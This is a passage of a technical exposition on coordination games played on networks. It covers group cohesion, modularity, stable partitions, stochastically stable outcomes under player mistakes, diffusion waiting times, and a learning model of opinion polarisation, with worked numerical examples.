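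The ring of four is a complete bipartite network, meaning that its players form two sets and each player is linked to everyone in the other set and no one in their own. McAlister and Fefferman prove that a complete bipartite network has an equilibrium partition into d parts exactly when d divides the sizes of both sets. The network with two sets of three therefore allows three actions to coexist, each used by one player from each set, although it does not allow two at q = 1/2. In all these partitions, a share 1/d of the links falls inside the parts, which is the share expected by chance, so the modularity is zero.

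In these examples the players are indifferent, so the equilibria are not strict. McAlister conjectures that an amodular network cannot have a strict equilibrium with more than one action. The conjecture is true. For two actions it follows from the bound above, because in a strict equilibrium the two cohesions add up to more than 1, which makes the modularity positive.

For more actions, let a_i be part i's share of all link ends, and let e_ij be the share of all link ends that belong to part i and lead to part j. If the network is amodular, separating part i from everyone else cannot give a positive modularity, so e_ii is at most a_i². In a strict equilibrium, every player has more neighbours in their own part than in any other. So for any two different parts i and j, e_ij is less than both e_ii and e_jj, and therefore less than a_i·a_j. Since the shares a_j sum to 1, adding up e_ij over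 all parts j, including i itself, gives a total less than a_i. But this total equals a_i by definition, so no such equilibrium exists.

### Stable partitions without visible communities

McAlister and Fefferman searched every connected network of up to seven players for equilibrium partitions. In networks of up to three players, only consensus is stable, but the proportion with another equilibrium grows quickly as the number of players increases further.

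| Players | Connected networks | Networks with an equilibrium partition into two or more parts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 21 | 8 |
| 6 | 112 | 64 |
| 7 | 853 | 534 |

One network of seven players has ten equilibrium partitions, counting consensus. Some of them depend on ties, so it would be a mistake to assume that each one identifies communities.

In larger networks, the existence of a stable partition is an even weaker sign of communities. Dense random networks have no built-in groups, and the modularity of any partition of them tends to zero as they grow. But Minzer, Sah and Sawhney proved that these networks almost always have a stable even split.

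Players who start from random actions seldom find such a split. McAlister and Fefferman generated 10,000 random networks and let players respond simultaneously from 500 random starting points on each. The more neighbours players had on average, the more often play ended in consensus. Other outcomes appeared mainly when the networks had barely enough links to be connected. McAlister and Fefferman conjecture that, for some range of densities, almost every large random network has a non-trivial equilibrium partition that players starting from random actions almost never reach. Communities may therefore matter more for whether players reach coexistence than for whether it is possible.

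### Counting strangers as well as neighbours

The pure coordination game favours large groups, since a player never loses by having more people on the same action. Felipe, Avrachenkov and Menasché (2025), in *From Leiden to Pleasure Island*, study a game that removes this bias. Each player chooses a community and earns 1 − γ for every neighbour in it, but loses γ for every member who is not a neighbour, where γ, the resolution, is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only neighbours count, which gives the pure coordination game.

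This game also has a potential, so players who move one at a time to improve their payoffs eventually stop. The potential is the quality score of the constant Potts model, a community detection method from statistical physics. On a network where every player has degree r, modularity is the same score with γ equal to r divided by the number of players, apart from a constant and a change of scale.

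Suppose everyone in the two-triangle network is in one community. A has two neighbours in it and three strangers, and earns 2(1 − γ) − 3γ = 2 − 5γ. A would earn 0 alone, so A leaves only if γ is above 0.4. The total score over all pairs is 7 − 15γ for one community and 6 − 6γ for two triangles, so the triangles score higher once γ is above 1/9. For γ between 1/9 and 0.4, the single community is therefore stable even though the triangles would score higher. As in the coordination game, the change requires three players to move, so no one player can make it alone.

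Felipe and colleagues call a player robust if no other community would offer more neighbours or fewer strangers. All six players are robust when the triangles are separate, since each has two neighbours and no strangers in its community, so the partition is stable at every resolution. This resembles the range of thresholds over which the triangles can keep different actions, except that γ changes how much strangers matter, while q changes how much a match on each action is worth. In experiments on artificial networks with known communities, Felipe and colleagues found that starting a detection algorithm from partitions with more robust players made it more accurate.

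### Two groups built into a random network

Researchers often test a detection method on random networks built around groups chosen in advance. Banisch and Olbrich use this design to ask how often two such groups, one with M players and the other with L, are both 1/2-cohesive. Two players are neighbours with probability 1 − p if they are in the same group and p if they are in different groups, independently of all other pairs.

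A member of the first group has M − 1 possible neighbours inside it and L outside. The probability of having exactly j neighbours inside is

I(j) = C(M − 1, j)·(1 − p)^j·p^(M − 1 − j),

where C(M − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose j players out of M − 1. The probability of having exactly k neighbours outside is

O(k) = C(L, k)·p^k·(1 − p)^(L − k).

The player falls short if k is larger than j. Adding up these cases gives the probability of falling short,

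f_M = sum over j of I(j) × (sum of O(k) over all k above j).

Exchanging M and L gives f_L for the other group. If players were independent, both groups would be 1/2-cohesive with probability

(1 − f_M)^M · (1 − f_L)^L.

For two groups of three and p = 0.2, a player has no neighbour inside with probability 0.04, one with probability 0.32 and two with probability 0.64. In these three cases, the probabilities of having more neighbours outside than inside are 0.488, 0.104 and 0.008. Weighting these by the probabilities of the three cases and adding gives f = 0.058, so both groups hold with probability 0.942⁶, or about 0.70.

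Treating the players as independent is an approximation, because a missing link inside a group brings both players it would have joined closer to falling short of the required share of neighbours in their group. The exact probability that both groups are cohesive, summed over all possible networks, is about 0.74 in this case. The error matters less in large networks. Mossel, Neeman and Sly (2014), in *Consistency thresholds for the planted bisection model*, show that whether one player has a majority of neighbours in their own group is nearly independent of whether another does.

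As two equal groups grow, each player's share of neighbours inside their own group approaches 1 − p. If p is below 1/2, the probability that a given player falls short shrinks exponentially with group size. This decline outweighs the growth in the number of players, so in large enough groups probably nobody falls short. If p is above 1/2, almost everyone falls short. The critical value of p therefore tends to 1/2.

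The critical p is lower in finite groups because it depends on the player with the smallest share of neighbours in their own group. When both link probabilities are close to 1/2 and each group has n members, the results of Mossel and colleagues imply that the gap between the probabilities must be about √(log n / n). Here the gap is 1 − 2p, so the critical p is roughly 0.36 for groups of 50, 0.44 for groups of 500 and 0.485 for groups of 10,000.

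Mossel and colleagues prove that a community detection algorithm can recover two equal planted groups without error exactly when, with probability approaching 1, every player has most of their neighbours in their own group. Ties aside, this is also the condition for the groups to keep different actions at q = 1/2. The last stage of their algorithm resembles the game because it gives each player the label that most of their neighbours have. This stage works because the earlier stages have already labelled almost everyone correctly.

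Recovering almost all of the players is easier, and is possible when all but a vanishing share of them have such a majority. Detection can then be nearly perfect even though the planted split is not stable. Coexistence may still survive because, as Banisch and Olbrich point out, a player with few links to their own group and many to the other can be counted as a member of the other. The two new groups may both be cohesive, which is one reason opposing opinions lasted more often in their simulations of learners than the formula predicts.

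Minimum cuts can also miss groups that are present in a network. *Community detection in graphs* (2009), a review of the field, describes a range of link densities in which planted groups have denser links within them than between them, but the partition with the smallest cut is unrelated to those groups. This happens because random variation in such networks creates other partitions that cut fewer links.

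### k-cores, conductance and strong communities

Some other measures are closer to cohesion because they apply to one group at a time. In a k-core, every member must have at least k neighbours inside the group. Like cohesion, this condition depends on the least attached member, but it ignores neighbours outside. The two conditions agree when everyone in the network has degree r, since k neighbours out of r is a share of k/r, but they can differ widely when degrees vary.

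Conductance does take outside links into account. It is the number of links that leave the group, divided by the number of link ends in the group or in the rest of the network, whichever is smaller. A low value indicates a well-separated group. For a group with at most half of all link ends, one minus the conductance is the average share of neighbours inside, with each member weighted by degree. Cohesion is the lowest such share for any member, so it cannot exceed this average. The 100 consecutive players on an endless line have a conductance of only 2/200, but their cohesion is 1/2.

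The strong community is the measure most similar to a cohesive set. Each of its members has more neighbours inside it than outside, which is equivalent to a cohesion above 1/2, so a strong community can keep either action at q = 1/2. However, the definition does not include the switching threshold. The first triangle, for example, is a strong community but cannot keep hunting stag.

| Measure | What it records | Value for the two triangles |
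|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Lowest share of neighbours inside | 2/3 for each |
| k-core | Lowest number of neighbours inside | 2 for each |
| Conductance | Links leaving, relative to link ends | 1/7 for each |
| Cut | Links between the parts | 1 |
| Modularity | Links inside, beyond the share expected by chance | 5/14 |

### Simulations on networks with and without communities

Tomassini and Pestelacci (2010), in *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks*, tested whether communities preserve both actions in practice. They used networks of about 1,000 players with roughly six neighbours each. Some were random, some were scale-free, meaning that a few players had very many links, and some came from a model designed to reproduce the clustering of real social networks. They also used a real coauthorship network of 1,024 researchers. Players revised their actions one at a time, chose best responses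 and kept their current action if indifferent.

When both actions had equal payoffs and half of the players started on each, runs on the scale-free networks often ended in consensus, while both actions always survived on the social networks. The average share of players on each action was about one half in both cases, so only the individual runs showed the difference. Tomassini and Pestelacci report a modularity of about 0.6 for the model social network and 0.3 for the scale-free one. The purely random networks gave much the same results as the scale-free ones, so a few highly connected players probably don't explain the difference.

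The less rewarding action also survived when the difference in payoffs was small. With payoffs of 0.55 and 0.45 for a match, q is 0.45, so a group needs a cohesion of 0.55 to keep the worse action. About 16 per cent of players still used it at the end, in both the model social network and the network of researchers, and they were concentrated in particular communities. Tomassini and Pestelacci did not measure the cohesion of those communities, so the result supports Morris's condition only indirectly. The modularity score of 0.3 for a network with almost no recognisable communities is also a reason not to treat modularity as a threshold for coexistence.

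One can also use the game to find communities. Arava (2017), in *Social Network Analysis Using Coordination Games*, runs 100 coordination games on a network, each from random starting actions. Players earn more for matching a neighbour with whom they share many friends. If two neighbours end on the same action in more than 95 per cent of the games, the method provisionally places them in the same community. A later step reconsiders doubtful cases and allows people to belong to several communities. In the outcome with the highest total payoff, everyone would choose the same action, so it would not distinguish any communities. The method therefore depends on players getting stuck at other stable configurations, and on the same groups staying together each time they do.

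## Stability when players sometimes make mistakes

In a stable configuration no player gains by switching alone, but people sometimes switch anyway, out of carelessness, curiosity or misjudgement. Suppose the two triangles use different actions and D, whose triangle uses action 0, switches to action 1 by mistake. If E or F revises their choice before D switches back, that player gains by adopting action 1 too, and soon all three use it. When players can make mistakes, cohesion keeps both actions in use only for a time, and how long depends on the kind of mistakes players make, the payoffs and the network.

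### Two rules for mistakes

At each step, one randomly chosen player revises their action. Under uniform mistakes, this player chooses the worse action with a small fixed probability μ, regardless of how much it lowers their payoff, and otherwise chooses a best response. *On the Formation of Interaction Networks in Social Coordination Games* (Jackson and Watts, 2001) uses this rule.

Under the log-linear rule, costly mistakes are rarer. If the two actions would earn the player u1 and u0, the probability of choosing action 1 is

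1 / (1 + e^(−β(u1 − u0))),

where β measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows it approaches a best response. Take the first payoffs, 3 for a match on action 1 and 2 for a match on action 0, and let the first triangle use action 1 and the second action 0. With β = 1, D would lose 1 by switching and does so in 27 per cent of revisions. C would lose 4 and switches in 1.8 per cent, and A would lose 6 and switches in 0.25 per cent.

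Under either rule, mistakes can lead from any configuration to any other, so in the long run play spends a fixed share of its time in each configuration, wherever it started. A configuration is stochastically stable if this share does not shrink to zero as the probability of a mistake approaches zero.

### Why coexistence is temporary

Under the log-linear rule, the potential function determines the share of time play spends in each configuration. If two configurations differ only in one player's action, and that player's payoff is higher by d in the second, then the potential is also higher by d. When that player revises, the second configuration is e^(βd) times as likely to result as the first. Moves between the two therefore balance if play spends e^(βd) times as long in the second as in the first. This holds for all such pairs at once if each configuration's share is proportional to e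 raised to β times its potential.

In the two-triangle network with β = 1, all six players use action 1 about 98 per cent of the time. The two forms of coexistence together account for 0.5 per cent of the time, and consensus on action 0 for 0.1 per cent. As β grows, the share of time spent in consensus on action 1 approaches 100 per cent.

The same happens on every connected network. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, prove that only a consensus can have the highest potential. In the simplified payoffs, a match on action 1 adds 1 − q to the potential and a match on action 0 adds q, so if q is below one half, consensus on action 1 gives every link its highest possible value. A configuration in which two groups use different actions is therefore not stochastically stable under this rule, however cohesive the groups are. In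 the stag hunt, this means that hare prevails in the long run, although it is the less rewarding action.

### Barriers and waiting times

To leave a stable configuration, play must first pass through configurations with lower potential. The barrier is the furthest the potential has to fall below its starting value on the easiest route. In the two triangles, the easiest routes are these:

| Start | Switches, in order | Potential along the way | Barrier |
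|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | D, E and F adopt action 1 | 15, 14, 15, 21 | 1 |
| Coexistence | C, A and B adopt action 0 | 15, 11, 10, 14 | 5 |
| Consensus on 0 | A, B and C adopt action 1 | 14, 10, 11, 15 | 4 |
| Consensus on 1 | F, E and D adopt action 0 | 21, 15, 14, 15 | 7 |

The waiting time grows exponentially with the barrier because play rarely reaches the lowest point of the route. While play stays near coexistence, it spends about e^(−βh) times as long in a configuration whose potential is lower by h as in coexistence itself. If play must pass through that configuration to leave, the expected wait is about e^(βh), multiplied by a factor that matters much less when β is large. With β = 3, e^(βh) is about 20 for a barrier of 1, 3.3 million for a barrier of 5 and 1.3 billion for a barrier of 7. Coexistence therefore ends fairly soon, almost always in consensus on action 1, and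 hardly ever returns.

When barriers are high, the long-run shares poorly predict what anyone will observe. *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2011) describes play over shorter periods using metastable distributions, which play approaches quickly and stays close to for a long time. On a complete network where neither action is risk-dominant, each consensus lasts for a time that grows faster than any power of the number of players, provided mistakes are rare enough. On a ring, play soon comes close to one consensus. If neither action is risk-dominant, the chance that play approaches a given consensus is almost equal to the share of players who started with that action.

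### When every mistake is equally likely

Uniform mistakes change how coexistence ends. One mistake by D, E or F can still lead to consensus on action 1, but one mistake by A can also lead to consensus on action 0. With A on action 0, only one of C's three neighbours uses action 1, so C switches, and B may follow before A switches back. This route hardly matters under the log-linear rule, because A's mistake lowers A's payoff by 6, while D's mistake lowers D's payoff by only 1. Under uniform mistakes, the two are equally likely. When μ is small, the possible orders of revision imply that one in five departures from coexistence ends in consensus on action 0. Coexistence lasts about 2.4/μ revisions on average.

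Consensus on action 1 is still the only stochastically stable configuration. Play needs two mistakes to leave it but can reach it from every other stable configuration through a series of single mistakes.

Uniform mistakes and the log-linear rule give different results on a star network. Jackson and Watts consider four players who earn 3 for a match on one action, 1 for a match on the other and nothing for a mismatch. On a complete network, it takes three mistakes to leave consensus on the better action and one to leave consensus on the worse. On a star, the outer players copy the centre, so a single mistake by the central player is enough to leave either consensus, and both are stochastically stable under uniform mistakes. Under the log-linear rule, the barriers on the star are 7 for leaving the better action and 1 for leaving the worse, so only consensus on the better action is stochastically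 stable.

The network also affects how quickly play reaches its long-run outcome. On a complete network with q = 0.4, about 40 per cent of the players must err at nearly the same time before the others switch to action 1, which is very unlikely in a large population. On a ring, one mistake can be enough, since each neighbour of the player who erred then has half of their neighbours on action 1. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that history largely determines play when everyone in a large population meets everyone else. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, reports that the speed of convergence on a ring does not depend on population size, and cites a result by Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi that in large enough populations with such local contacts, the outcome no longer depends on the rule for mistakes.

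### Copying the best earner

The results above assume that players aim for a best response. If players instead copy whoever earns most, they can settle on the efficient action even when it is risky. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games* (Guo, 2023) contrasts research on best response with research on imitation. Robson and Vega-Redondo found that imitation makes the efficient consensus the only stochastically stable one when players meet at random, and Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer found that an efficient action can spread through a network from a small group of imitators.

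The stag hunt on a ring shows why. Suppose each hunter plays with the two nearest neighbours but can see what everyone up to two places away earns. Three hunters in a row hunt stag and the rest hunt hare. The middle stag hunter earns 8, the two at the ends earn 4 each, and every hare hunter earns 6. The nearest hare hunter on each side sees the middle hunter earning 8 and switches to stag, although this will at first earn only 4. The row grows by two and has a larger interior, so the process continues. If the hunters played best responses instead, the row would shrink from its ends.

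If hunters could see only their immediate neighbours, stag would not spread, because the hare hunters next to the row would see nobody earning more than 6.

### Close-knit groups

In *The Diffusion of Innovations in Social Networks*, Young (2016) studies when a risk-dominant action spreads quickly, regardless of population size, among players who follow the log-linear rule. He uses a stricter condition than cohesion. A group S is r-close-knit if, for every non-empty part T of S (including S itself), the number of links joining a member of T to a member of S, counting each link once, is at least r times the sum of the degrees of T's members.

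When T is a single player, the ratio is that player's share of neighbours inside the group, so every r-close-knit group is also r-cohesive. The converse is false because cohesion depends only on each member's own share. The first triangle has cohesion 2/3, but the whole triangle has three internal links and a total degree of 7, so it is only 3/7-close-knit. No group can be more than 1/2-close-knit, since each internal link adds 2 to the total degree.

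If r is above q, the potential is highest when the whole group uses action 1, as long as everyone outside stays on action 0. The triangle narrowly meets this condition, since its r is 3/7 and q is 0.4. The potential is also only slightly higher when the first triangle alone uses action 1 (15) than when nobody does (14).

On a square grid with the same payoffs, a square of four players has cohesion 1/2 but is only 1/4-close-knit. If these four play action 1 and the players around them play action 0, the configuration is therefore stable but fragile. A mistake by a corner player lowers that player's payoff by 2 and leads the others to drop action 1, while a mistake that would let the square grow lowers a player's payoff by 3. Young calls this the unravelling problem. The problem eases as squares get larger, although their cohesion stays at 1/2. Removing one side of a square of nine takes two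 successive mistakes, each with a payoff loss of 2, while adding a row still takes only one mistake, with a loss of 3, so such squares tend to grow.

A square with sides of h players is (1/2 − 1/(2h))-close-knit, so it needs sides of at least six to pass Young's test at q = 0.4. The test is stricter than growth requires, because it assumes no help from players outside the group. Every part of the group must also pass. Young gives an example of a group on the grid with a ratio of 0.4125 overall but 0.375 for four players in a protruding corner, where the group can begin to unravel.

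Suppose every player belongs to a close-knit group of at most k members, with r above q and q below one half. Young proves that when β is large enough, the time until nearly everyone is likely to be using action 1, the risk-dominant action, has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the size of the population. The proof compares actual play with an imaginary process in which everyone outside one group always uses action 0. Even then, the group soon adopts action 1 and mostly keeps it. In actual play some outsiders use action 1, so the group is at least as likely to use it. All the groups can adopt action 1 at the same time, so the limit doesn't grow with the population.

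The groups must be small because some members have to adopt action 1 by mistake before the others benefit from adopting it. One mistake is enough in a triangle, but a large, dense group needs many.

### How the network sets the waiting time

Montanari and Saberi (2010), in *The spread of innovations in social networks*, calculate how the whole network affects the waiting time until everyone uses the risk-dominant action, starting from the worst starting point. As mistakes become rare, this time grows exponentially with the product of β and a barrier that depends on the network and the payoffs.

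On networks where players are linked only to others nearby, as on a line or a grid, the barrier stays below a fixed limit however many players there are. On random networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, at least three, the barrier grows in proportion to the number of players if the new action has only a small advantage. The same is true of networks with a few very highly connected players.

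The difference comes from how many links adopting groups have to outsiders. A square of k² players on a grid has only 4k such links, so as it grows, the gains from matches inside it come to outweigh the losses at its boundary. In a random network, any group of up to half the players has outside links in proportion to its size, so if q is close to one half, the potential keeps falling until a large part of the population has adopted.

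Long-distance links can therefore slow adoption. Montanari and Saberi simulated 1,000 players on a line, each with three extra links to players further away. The waiting time rose steeply when more of these links covered long distances.

They also prove that a densely connected group with few links to outsiders can by itself slow adoption, as one would expect of a cohesive group that keeps playing the old action. Small groups of this kind help a new action become established, while large ones can block it for a very long time.

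*The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (2020) seems to conflict with this, because it gives an upper bound, for any network, on the expected time until a given share of players adopt an innovation. The bound cannot hold for every combination of payoffs and noise, since Montanari and Saberi's waiting time grows without bound on random networks. Montanari and Saberi's result concerns very rare mistakes and a small advantage for the new action. The network matters less when mistakes are common or the advantage is large.

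### More links and noisier players

Wang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed amount of noise, adding a link always raises the long-run share of time spent in the risk-dominant consensus. In the running example, a new link adds 3 to the potential of consensus on action 1, and 3, 2 or 0 to that of any other configuration. With β = 0.5, everyone uses action 1 66 per cent of the time on the two-triangle network, and 80 per cent of the time if a second link joins B and E.

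This is compatible with slow adoption on well-connected networks, because additional links can raise both the barriers and the share of the consensus that eventually wins. The result also depends on adding up payoffs over links, so that a player with more neighbours has more to lose by a mistake and makes fewer. When everyone has K neighbours, Wang and colleagues find that a value of β inversely proportional to K guarantees a given probability of consensus. If players responded to their average payoff per neighbour instead, this guarantee would not improve as K grew.

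Wang and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of links, very noisy players coordinate best when everyone has the same number of neighbours, or as nearly as possible. Whether such a network is best at every level of noise remains open. Zhang and Vasconcelos (2024), in *On the role of network structure in learning to coordinate with bounded rationality*, had stated that any network with equal degrees does better than any network with unequal degrees and the same number of players and links. This claim is too strong, because a network where everyone has three neighbours may consist of two halves joined by one link. If q is close to one half and mistakes are rare, those halves will use different actions more often than the halves of a network with slightly unequal degrees and no such weak point.

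### How long a cohesive group holds out

Cohesion alone does not determine how long a group can protect its action. Replace each triangle in the running example with a complete network of m players, still joined by a single link. The barriers, with payoffs of 3 and 2, are then as follows:

| Players per group | Cohesion of each group | Consensus on 0 to coexistence | Coexistence to consensus on 1 | Coexistence to consensus on 0 |
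|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 42 | 39 | 85 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 164 | 161 | 352 |

Increasing the group size from ten players to twenty raises cohesion by only 0.05 but roughly quadruples the barriers, because the barriers grow with the number of links inside the group. With β = 1, the time for which the second group keeps action 0 includes a factor of about 3 for a triangle, 3,000 for a group of five and 9 × 10^16 for a group of ten. A group of ten would in practice keep the less favoured action forever, even though that configuration is not stochastically stable.

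These figures are so large partly because the log-linear rule makes mistakes extremely rare in dense groups, where each member has many matches to lose. Under uniform mistakes, the times for large groups are shorter but still grow exponentially with group size. If indifferent players keep their current action, one mistake can convert a triangle to action 1, but a group of ten needs four mistakes at nearly the same time and a group of twenty needs eight. With μ = 0.01, the expected waits are about 240 revisions for the triangle, four million for the group of ten and 700 billion for the group of twenty.

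How long a minority lasts also depends on which action it uses. A barrier of 85 protects a group of ten that uses action 1 in a larger population that uses action 0. If the two actions are swapped, the barrier is only 39.

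## Learning payoffs from one neighbour's reply at a time

Players who make random mistakes still know what each action would earn them against all their neighbours. People usually learn this piecemeal. Someone who voices a political opinion to a colleague learns what that colleague thinks of it, but not what the other colleagues think or what reaction the opposite opinion would have drawn. Under such sequential feedback, payoff information arrives one interaction at a time and only for the action just used. Banisch and Olbrich modelled players who learn in this way and asked whether cohesive groups can still keep different opinions. They can for a very long time, but not forever on a finite connected network.

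### The rules of the model

There are two opinions, coded as 1 and −1. Each player keeps an estimated value for each of them, Q(1) and Q(−1), and favours the opinion with the higher value. At every step, chance picks a speaker and one of the speaker's neighbours. The speaker usually voices the favoured opinion, but with a small probability ε, the exploration rate, voices the other one. The neighbour answers honestly with their own favoured opinion. The speaker's payoff r is 1 if the two agree and −1 if they disagree, and the speaker then updates the value of the opinion just voiced:

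new Q = (1 − α)·Q + α·r.

The other value does not change. The learning rate α is the weight given to the newest payoff. With α = 0.05, a value of 0.4 rises to 0.43 after agreement and falls to 0.33 after disagreement. Most of Banisch and Olbrich's simulations use this learning rate and an exploration rate of 0.1.

The model does not assume, as many earlier models of polarisation had to, that people are repelled by those with other views or stop listening to them. Only the speaker explores and learns, so an exploratory remark has no effect on the neighbour who hears it. A player influences others only through honest replies, which change only once the player comes to favour the other opinion. Under the rules for random mistakes, by contrast, neighbours respond to a mistaken action as they would to any other.

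### What a learner comes to believe

Suppose a player's neighbours never change their opinions, and let m be the average of those opinions. If two neighbours hold opinion 1 and one holds −1, m is 1/3. Voicing opinion 1 to a random neighbour then earns m on average, and voicing −1 earns −m. Each time the player voices opinion 1, the expected new value is

(1 − α)·Q(1) + α·m,

so the expected distance between Q(1) and m shrinks by a factor of 1 − α. In the same way Q(−1) approaches −m. Exploration ensures that the player keeps voicing both opinions, so both values eventually settle around these limits, wherever they started.

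The gap between the two limits is 2m, which is positive exactly when more than half of the neighbours hold opinion 1. The learner therefore ends up making the same choice as a player who knows the payoffs of a coordination game in which a match earns 1 and a mismatch −1. The switching threshold of that game is 1/2, so two groups that each have cohesion of at least 1/2 can keep different opinions.

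The value of the favoured opinion settles faster than the value of the other. At a learning rate of 0.05, an initial error in either value halves after the player has stated that opinion about 14 times. This takes about 15 turns as speaker for the favoured opinion and about 140 for the other.

Banisch and Olbrich tested the argument on two neighbouring players who connect two groups, as C and D do in the running example. One player has ten supporters who all hold −1, and the other has two who hold 1. Expressing their own group's opinion earns the first player (10 − 1)/11 = 9/11 on average and the second (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. Both players started with strong convictions against their own group, but their values still moved quickly to the predicted payoffs. The player with two supporters is in the same position as a bridge player in the two-triangle network.

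### Simulations from mixed starting opinions

Fixed neighbours make the calculation easy, but in the full model all players learn at once. In one run, Banisch and Olbrich placed 100 players at random points in a square and linked each pair less than 0.175 of the square's side length apart. Opinions were mixed at the start, so most players heard about as much disagreement as agreement and their convictions weakened. After 2,500 steps, or about 25 statements per player, regions of like-minded players had formed. Convictions then grew stronger inside these regions, because nearly every reply was an agreement.

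The values stayed weak at the borders. One player ended up with six neighbours on one opinion and four on the other, which gives values of only 0.2 and −0.2. Banisch and Olbrich expected this player to keep the majority's opinion most of the time but occasionally switch by chance.

They then varied the linking distance and ran 100 simulations at each setting, with 20,000 steps per player. With 500 players and distances between 0.1 and 0.15, almost every network was connected and almost every run ended with both opinions in use. Players in these networks have between 16 and 35 neighbours on average, so the networks are not sparse. Longer distances produced denser networks whose regions were less distinct, and runs usually ended in consensus.

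On purely random networks of 200 players, runs ended in consensus whenever the network was connected, even at densities where both opinions survived on the spatial networks. A random network may well have a stable split, as the results on internal partitions show, but learners who start from mixed opinions do not reach it. The best-response players that McAlister and Fefferman simulated seldom reached one either. Stable splits are easy to reach on spatial networks because neighbours of neighbours are often neighbours, so a small cluster that happens to agree already has fairly high cohesion.

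### Two planted groups

In a second experiment, Banisch and Olbrich studied how long an existing split lasts. They used the random networks with two planted groups described earlier, with link probabilities of p between the groups and 1 − p within them. Every player started with the strongest possible convictions, a value of 1 for their own group's opinion and −1 for the other. They again did 100 runs of 20,000 steps per player for each setting, and counted a split as persistent if the players had not reached consensus by the end.

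Polarisation persisted roughly where the formula for the cohesion of both groups predicts. With a learning rate of 0.01 and groups of between 10 and 500 players, it usually survived at low p and broke down at high p, and the change came near the predicted value. There were deviations in both directions:

| Setting | Result compared with the prediction |
|---|---|
| Two groups of 500, learning rate 0.01 | Polarisation broke down at a lower p |
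| Two groups of 50, learning rate 0.05 | Polarisation broke down at a clearly lower p |
| Two groups of 50, very low learning rates, p above 0.39 | Close agreement |
| Two groups of 50, very low learning rates, p below 0.39 | Polarisation persisted more often |

Banisch and Olbrich attribute the early breakdowns to errors in the players' estimates, which can start a cascade when a group's cohesion is close to one half. They attribute the extra persistence to regrouping, in which a poorly attached player joins the other group.

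Slow learning is another possible reason for the extra persistence. A player with 24 of 50 neighbours inside the planted group should leave it, because the group's opinion is worth −0.04 to this player and the other opinion 0.04. In 20,000 turns, the player explores about 2,000 times. At a learning rate of 0.001, that raises the player's estimate of the other opinion's value only from −1 to about −0.10, so the player still favours the group's opinion when the run ends. At 0.0001, even a player who met only disagreement would need more than 19,000 turns to change opinion. The runs at that rate in which polarisation ended were therefore probably longer than 20,000 steps per player. Some of the persistence at low rates may reflect the starting convictions rather than the network.

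### How large the errors are

The size of the estimation errors follows from the update rule. A value is a weighted average of past replies, in which the newest has weight α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on. A single reply is 1 or −1 with average m, so its variance is 1 − m². If replies are independent, the variance of the estimate is the sum of the squared weights times the variance of a reply. The squared weights add up to α²/(1 − (1 − α)²), which simplifies to α/(2 − α). Once the starting value has faded, each estimate therefore has a variance of

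α(1 − m²)/(2 − α).

Now let the two triangles hold different opinions. A, B, E and F hear only agreement with their own group's opinion and only disagreement with the other. For them m is 1 or −1, the variance is zero, and they make no errors at all. The errors come from C and D. For each of them, the group's opinion is worth 1/3 and the other −1/3, a true gap of 2/3. The two estimates rest on different replies, so their variances add up:

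| Learning rate | Standard deviation of the estimated gap | True gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 7.1 |

If the errors followed a normal distribution, a bridge player would favour the wrong opinion about once in 1,100 observations at a learning rate of 0.05 and about once in a trillion at 0.01. The true distribution is not normal, since values stay between −1 and 1, but the contrast between the two rates holds. Starting from its average of 1/3, the value of the group's opinion can drop below −1/3 after 14 disagreements in a row at the higher rate, compared with 69 at the lower rate. Each reply is a disagreement with probability only 1/3, so the longer run is far less likely.

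The same calculation explains why large groups break down early. Their critical p is closer to one half, where even a typical player has only a small majority of like-minded neighbours. For groups of 50, the critical p is about 0.36. At that level a typical player has an average m of 0.28 and, at a learning rate of 0.01, a gap of nearly six standard deviations. For groups of 500, the critical p is about 0.44, where m is 0.12 and the gap is only 2.4 standard deviations. About 8 of the 1,000 players would then favour the wrong opinion at any moment, and each one weakens the majorities of the others. Raising the learning rate to 0.05 has much the same effect on the smaller groups, because it cuts their gap to 2.6 standard deviations.

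### Why an unlucky estimate lasts

The calculation treats the two estimates alike, although players voice one opinion more often than the other. Suppose D overestimates the payoff from the other triangle's opinion and starts to favour it. D now voices it in nine turns out of ten, hears mostly disagreement, and soon corrects the error. If D underestimates the payoff from its own triangle's opinion after a run of bad luck, D voices that opinion only when exploring, so the estimate stays low.

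For example, suppose the value of the triangle's own opinion has fallen to −0.43 while the value of the other opinion is −0.33. At a learning rate of 0.05, three explorations are enough on average to close the gap of 0.1. D explores only once in ten turns, so this takes about 30 turns, unless the other value drops first. If D sampled the lower-valued opinion every turn, it would take about three turns.

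During this time D gives the wrong answer to E and F, who now each have one neighbour holding each opinion. They don't switch at once, because each starts with a value of 1 for its own opinion and −1 for the other. The first value falls towards 0 fairly quickly, but the second rises slowly because E and F seldom voice that opinion. After 150 turns of mixed replies, the gap has shrunk from 2 to about 0.46, which is still around two standard deviations. The rare sampling that prolongs D's error therefore also protects E and F, and most of D's lapses end before they can spread. Coexistence breaks down only if a lapse is unusually long or several occur close together.

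### Unequal payoffs

The model covers only a threshold of one half, but the same learning rule works for other payoffs. Suppose the players learn the first payoffs of the running example, 3 for a match on action 1 and 2 for a match on action 0. If a share x of the neighbours use action 1, the learned values of actions 1 and 0 tend to 3x and 2(1 − x). These are equal at the switching threshold, x = 0.4.

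The bridge players, C and D, are no longer equally likely to make errors. With the first triangle on action 1 and the second on action 0, C's values for actions 1 and 0 tend to 2 and 2/3, while D's tend to 1 and 4/3. The estimated gap between the two values has the same variance for both players, but at a learning rate of 0.01 the true gap is 11 standard deviations for C and only 2.8 for D. D will therefore make nearly all the errors, so coexistence will most likely end in consensus on action 1, as it does when players make log-linear mistakes.

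### Why coexistence must end

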